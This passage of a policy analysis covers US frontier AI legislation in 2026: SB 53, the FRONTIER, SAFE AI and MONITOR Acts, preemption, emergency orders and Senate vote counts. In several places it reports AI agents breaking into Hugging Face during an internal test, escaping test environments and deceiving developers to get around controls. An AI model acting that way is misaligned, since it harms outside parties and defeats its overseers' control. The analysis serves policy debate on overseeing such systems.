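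SB 53 also has an odd gap, because it counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was killed or injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, and it might have required OpenAI to report the attack, but lawyers could dispute whether it applied.

These laws look much more like older arm's-length regulation than like industrial policy. Neither state offered developers money for complying or took shares in them. The closest parallel is securities law, which requires companies to disclose their risks and punishes them for lying. SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster, but developers don't have to accept a safety duty to use it.

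In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 a year after its passage, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The version of the federal FRONTIER Act that House members introduced in July 2026 already copies some of SB 53's wording, including its threshold of 10^26 operations and its figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The bill would also close the gap in California's law by counting any loss of control as an incident.

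### The fight over preemption

Technology companies have long complained that each of the fifty states could write a different AI law. They would prefer federal law to override state law, which is called preemption, and Congress has argued about what the companies should accept in return.

The House started with a moratorium, passed in May 2025, that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years without creating any federal safety duties. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, and wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and plans for reducing risk. Senators tried to save the moratorium by making it a condition of federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

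In December 2025, President Trump tried another way to curb state AI laws. He signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over those laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override the states' laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the companies still needed Congress to do it.

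In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft Great American AI Act that would trade state authority for federal rules. States would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override three state laws on frontier developers. In return, developers would face incident reporting like California's and regular audits by licensed private companies, with a main penalty of $1 million per violation. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the audits annoyed parts of the industry. The draft would also write CAISI into law with $100 million a year, according to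 a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI.

Seven weeks later the two sponsors turned the draft's frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party as co-sponsors (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). They narrowed the preemption so that it covered only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. But the clause was still aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

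In September, Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a larger trade in a Senate AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The Commerce Secretary might also gain the power to ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws.

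The senators could not agree on who would run the safety tests or how far to go overall (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the session after the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The price of preemption rose with nearly every proposal:

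| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override | What developers would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House moratorium | Most AI laws, for ten years | Nothing |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Laws on model development, for three years | Published plans, incident reports, private audits |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Frontier rules on transparency, audits and incidents | Plans, audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders |
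| September 2026 | Senate draft | State AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block models |
| December 2026 | SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER | None that are stronger | Outside testing and a power to block models |

### Three bills in December

Three members of the House released a draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 2 December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act. All three bills would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

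| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers |
| Approval required before release | No, but models must meet federal standards | Yes | No |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
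| Limits on automated AI research | CAISI could impose them | Not directly | Not directly |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The biggest difference is who must act before a dangerous model comes out. Under MONITOR, a developer can't release an advanced model until the regulator approves it, so a slow or understaffed office delays the launch, whereas under SAFE and FRONTIER the launch would go ahead. MONITOR is therefore the safest of the three if the regulator is short of staff, but companies would also complain about it most. Aircraft certification works the same way, but the aviation regulator has had decades to learn what a safe airliner looks like.

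SAFE has the broadest scope. Its evaluators would test a model both before internal use and before release, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek damages without waiting for a regulator. The July version of FRONTIER instead relied on fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

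SAFE is also the first of these bills to deal directly with AI that improves itself. Laboratories already use AI in their research, and if AI took over that research entirely, each model could help build a better successor faster than people could check the results. The draft would let CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or limit development inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as the power to ban fully automated AI research. In Gan's model of the race, a limit made a difference when it bound every laboratory, while one company's restraint achieved little.

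Measuring capability growth would be difficult. A developer could keep a strong model away from the evaluators' usual tests, or improve it in ways those tests don't capture. A limit on computing power is easier to check, but it restrains capabilities less as methods improve.

The July FRONTIER text already has this problem, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the new office raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, after two years a developer could match today's smallest covered model with an eighth of the computing power, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the new model would be exempt. The sponsors evidently worried more about burdening small companies than about missing dangerous models. The bill also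 exempts smaller developers, as measured by revenue and spending, from most duties.

### How much discretion the bills would leave

Each bill would replace some of the improvised control over releases with powers granted by Congress. The Center for American Progress and others call the current control de facto licensing. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The July FRONTIER text is more restrictive, and its emergency procedure is the most detailed that any sponsor has published.

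Under that text, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has five steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and, unless the danger is too urgent, gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem.
2. A provisional order takes effect for up to 45 days. It must state its reasons and what the developer has to do to end it.
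3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
5. A federal court in Washington can then review the decision, with a further appeal.

The June shutdown lasted 18 days, which would have been within the time limit for a provisional order. But Anthropic would have received written reasons, and probably a chance to repair its safeguards before the shutdown. The government would not have had to treat a question typed in Ohio as an export. It would, however, have needed evidence of a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property, and a technique that found a few minor software flaws might not have been enough.

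The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still get around it by giving another reason. The Commerce Department, for example, could say it was protecting controlled technology, which is roughly what it said in June. A court would then have to decide whether that reason was genuine. The clause would probably work better if it named export controls.

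The procedure also depends on having enough staff. *Radical Optionality* called for a well-funded testing agency, and the June draft would have paid for one. The July bill gave the job to a new under secretary instead, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill gave this official no budget and no special power to hire. The under secretary would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules, and could easily have missed that deadline if the office spent those months looking for staff.

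Even SAFE, the strictest bill, would leave a lot to the judgement of the Commerce Secretary, who would decide whether a model seems unacceptably dangerous. Presidents choose and dismiss commerce secretaries, and one who wanted the boom to continue could avoid ever issuing an order. FRONTIER's July text partly addressed this problem by letting state attorneys general opt in and seek the fines. This would have let states enforce the law if the federal government did not, though Trahan's summary presents it as an administrative detail.

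### Who wants binding rules

Supporters of AI legislation come from both the left and the right of Congress. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who distrusts big technology companies, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed licences for advanced AI in 2023. In September 2026 they were pressing their leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent, wanted to ban superintelligence, and John Kennedy, a conservative from Louisiana, was about to introduce a bill for an AI kill switch (Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A Democrat and a Republican had already introduced a kill switch bill in the House in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down, suspend them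 or shut them off (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*).

Outside Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised a letter to Senate leaders that September. AI safety groups signed it alongside Consumer Reports, the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that left states free to go further. A parents' group and an AI safety group worry about different harms, so they might disagree about the details of a bill, but neither trusts the companies to write the rules.

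The developers also want federal legislation, with conditions. In June, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", under which Congress would turn recent state laws into a national standard. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Evaluators, whom the laboratories could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

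Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft's threshold for emergency orders would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That may be true, but July's FRONTIER Act had a similar threshold and would have ruled out other ways of stopping a model, and most safety groups liked it. A high threshold is more tolerable in a bill that also requires thorough audits. Anthropic has more reason than any other company to want limits on shutdowns because it has been subject to one, and its draft served its commercial interest as well as whatever principles were behind it.

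Opposition comes mainly from free-market groups and investors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants insurers and courts to handle AI risk, and the Mercatus Center objected even to Biden's reporting scheme. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have funded Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. It campaigns for light national rules and against state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports safety regulation. Brockman has since joined Altman in calling for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", which suggests that the industry's position is less settled than its campaign spending implies.

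Some defenders of markets support regulation, too. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank, praised FRONTIER because private verifiers would compete for customers. Its paper *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* argues that no developer would choose a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers might prefer a lenient one, as they might under Ball's plan. Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the fault.

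FRONTIER's preemption clause divided the safety groups. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock, a co-author of *Radical Optionality*, who called the July version the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction but expected it to be hard to pass. AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, also liked it but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The revised bill does not preempt stronger state laws, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. He may have left for other reasons, but Republicans who joined mainly to get preemption have little to gain from a bill without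 it.

### Ideas, incidents or elections?

Hawley and Sanders both reject market-first economics, but there are few votes with which to test whether the decline of neoliberalism explains the demand for AI rules. The best known, the 99 to 1 defeat of the moratorium, is weak evidence because senators who wanted strict AI laws voted the same way as conservatives who only objected to Washington overruling their states. Even Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clear that it would fail.

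Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican and sponsor of SAFE, said that companies should "show they've done their homework" and that the bill "leaves room for Utah" to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A lawmaker could make both arguments without doubting markets. Obernolte's bill likewise relied on disclosure and competing private auditors, which are standard tools of the regulatory state that Majone described in the 1990s.

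The timing also suggests that events, rather than economic ideas, drove the change in proposals. Between June and December 2026, the leading proposals went from pairing audits with a three-year freeze on state laws to letting the government block models, with no freeze on state laws. Economic philosophies don't change that much in six months, but during those months AI agents broke into outside companies and the government took two models off the market. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the kill-switch bill, which came out soon after the Hugging Face attack, as a response to it. Representative Sara Jacobs, who co-sponsors SAFE, also cited models that "break out of test environments" and hack other companies.

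Distrust of markets probably explains which lawmakers supported regulation first. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted licences three years before Mythos, when most of their colleagues were content to hold hearings. The incidents then brought in people like Maloy, who had other reasons. If that is right, the incidents produced most of the movement in 2026, and long-standing critics of big technology companies supplied some of the ready-made proposals.

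Public opinion changed less than the bills did. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Congress did not act on this for a year, presumably because few people chose their representative based on AI. Hashim and colleagues report that in a more recent poll, commissioned by Transformer, voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown. People often endorse safety in polls, so it matters more whether they would vote against a candidate who disagreed. Politicians now seem to think that some would. Schiff, Trahan and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran have published essays urging Congress or their parties to respond to public worries about AI.

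The midterm elections at first delayed legislation. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that the chance to act before the vote had essentially gone. Then the Democrats won both chambers, and two of the three strong bills came out within a month of the election. Sponsors who know that a bill can't pass in the few weeks left in this Congress have no reason to weaken it, so these drafts are better read as opening bids for the next one. Some of the movement since June may therefore be reversed once bargaining starts.

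### The arithmetic from January 2027

Every bill that has not become law dies when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. A Democratic majority in the House can pass a bill without Republican votes if its members stay together. The Senate is harder, because opponents can hold up most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. If the Democrats and their allies hold 51 seats, they need nine Republicans. Four Republicans, Hawley, Kennedy, Cruz and Thune, have each shown interest in some kind of frontier AI rule, but the draft that Cruz and Thune were negotiating overrode state laws.

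President Trump can then veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. In this example the Democrats would need sixteen Republican senators to join them.

| What the bill needs | Senate votes | Republicans needed if Democrats hold 51 seats |
|---|---|---|
| To end debate | 60 | 9 |
| To survive a veto | 67 | 16 |

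The Senate lets budget bills pass with a simple majority, but they may contain only measures that mainly affect taxes or spending. Democrats could use one to fund CAISI, but almost certainly not to make developers test their models. The president could also veto a budget bill, like any other bill.

The annual defence bill, which already includes the chip controls, would be a better vehicle. Presidents dislike vetoing it. When Trump did so in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a legal protection for internet companies, Congress overrode him with large majorities from both parties. The armed services committees would have to accept an AI safety law in a bill about the military, however, and a Republican minority could still object.

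Trump might also sign a bill. He has refused to put "brakes" on AI, but he endorsed a kill switch in April 2026 and asked for a single national framework in his December 2025 order. A deal might look like the September Senate draft, which includes a power to block models in exchange for an end to most state AI laws. Preemption and a safety law both need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans who want the first and Democrats who want the second need each other's support. Without a deal, developers will keep facing state disclosure laws and unpredictable demands from Washington. They dislike both, so they have a reason to lobby for a deal.

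Whether Democrats should accept such a bargain depends on how the law would work in practice. If it worked as written, they would give up little by trading SB 53 and the RAISE Act for independent testing and a power to stop dangerous models. But the states would also lose the right to pass stronger laws later, and if the Commerce Department neglected its new duties, nobody would be enforcing anything. AVERI's proposal to keep state laws until the federal rules are working would reduce that risk, and letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law would reduce it further.

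The date of passage would also determine which president applied the rules. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law, so unless Trump signed it by 20 July 2027, those provisions would begin under his successor. The emergency powers would start almost at once. For the first year and a half, a law meant to limit executive discretion would mainly give the Commerce Secretary undisputed power to halt a model, before any of the safety standards existed.
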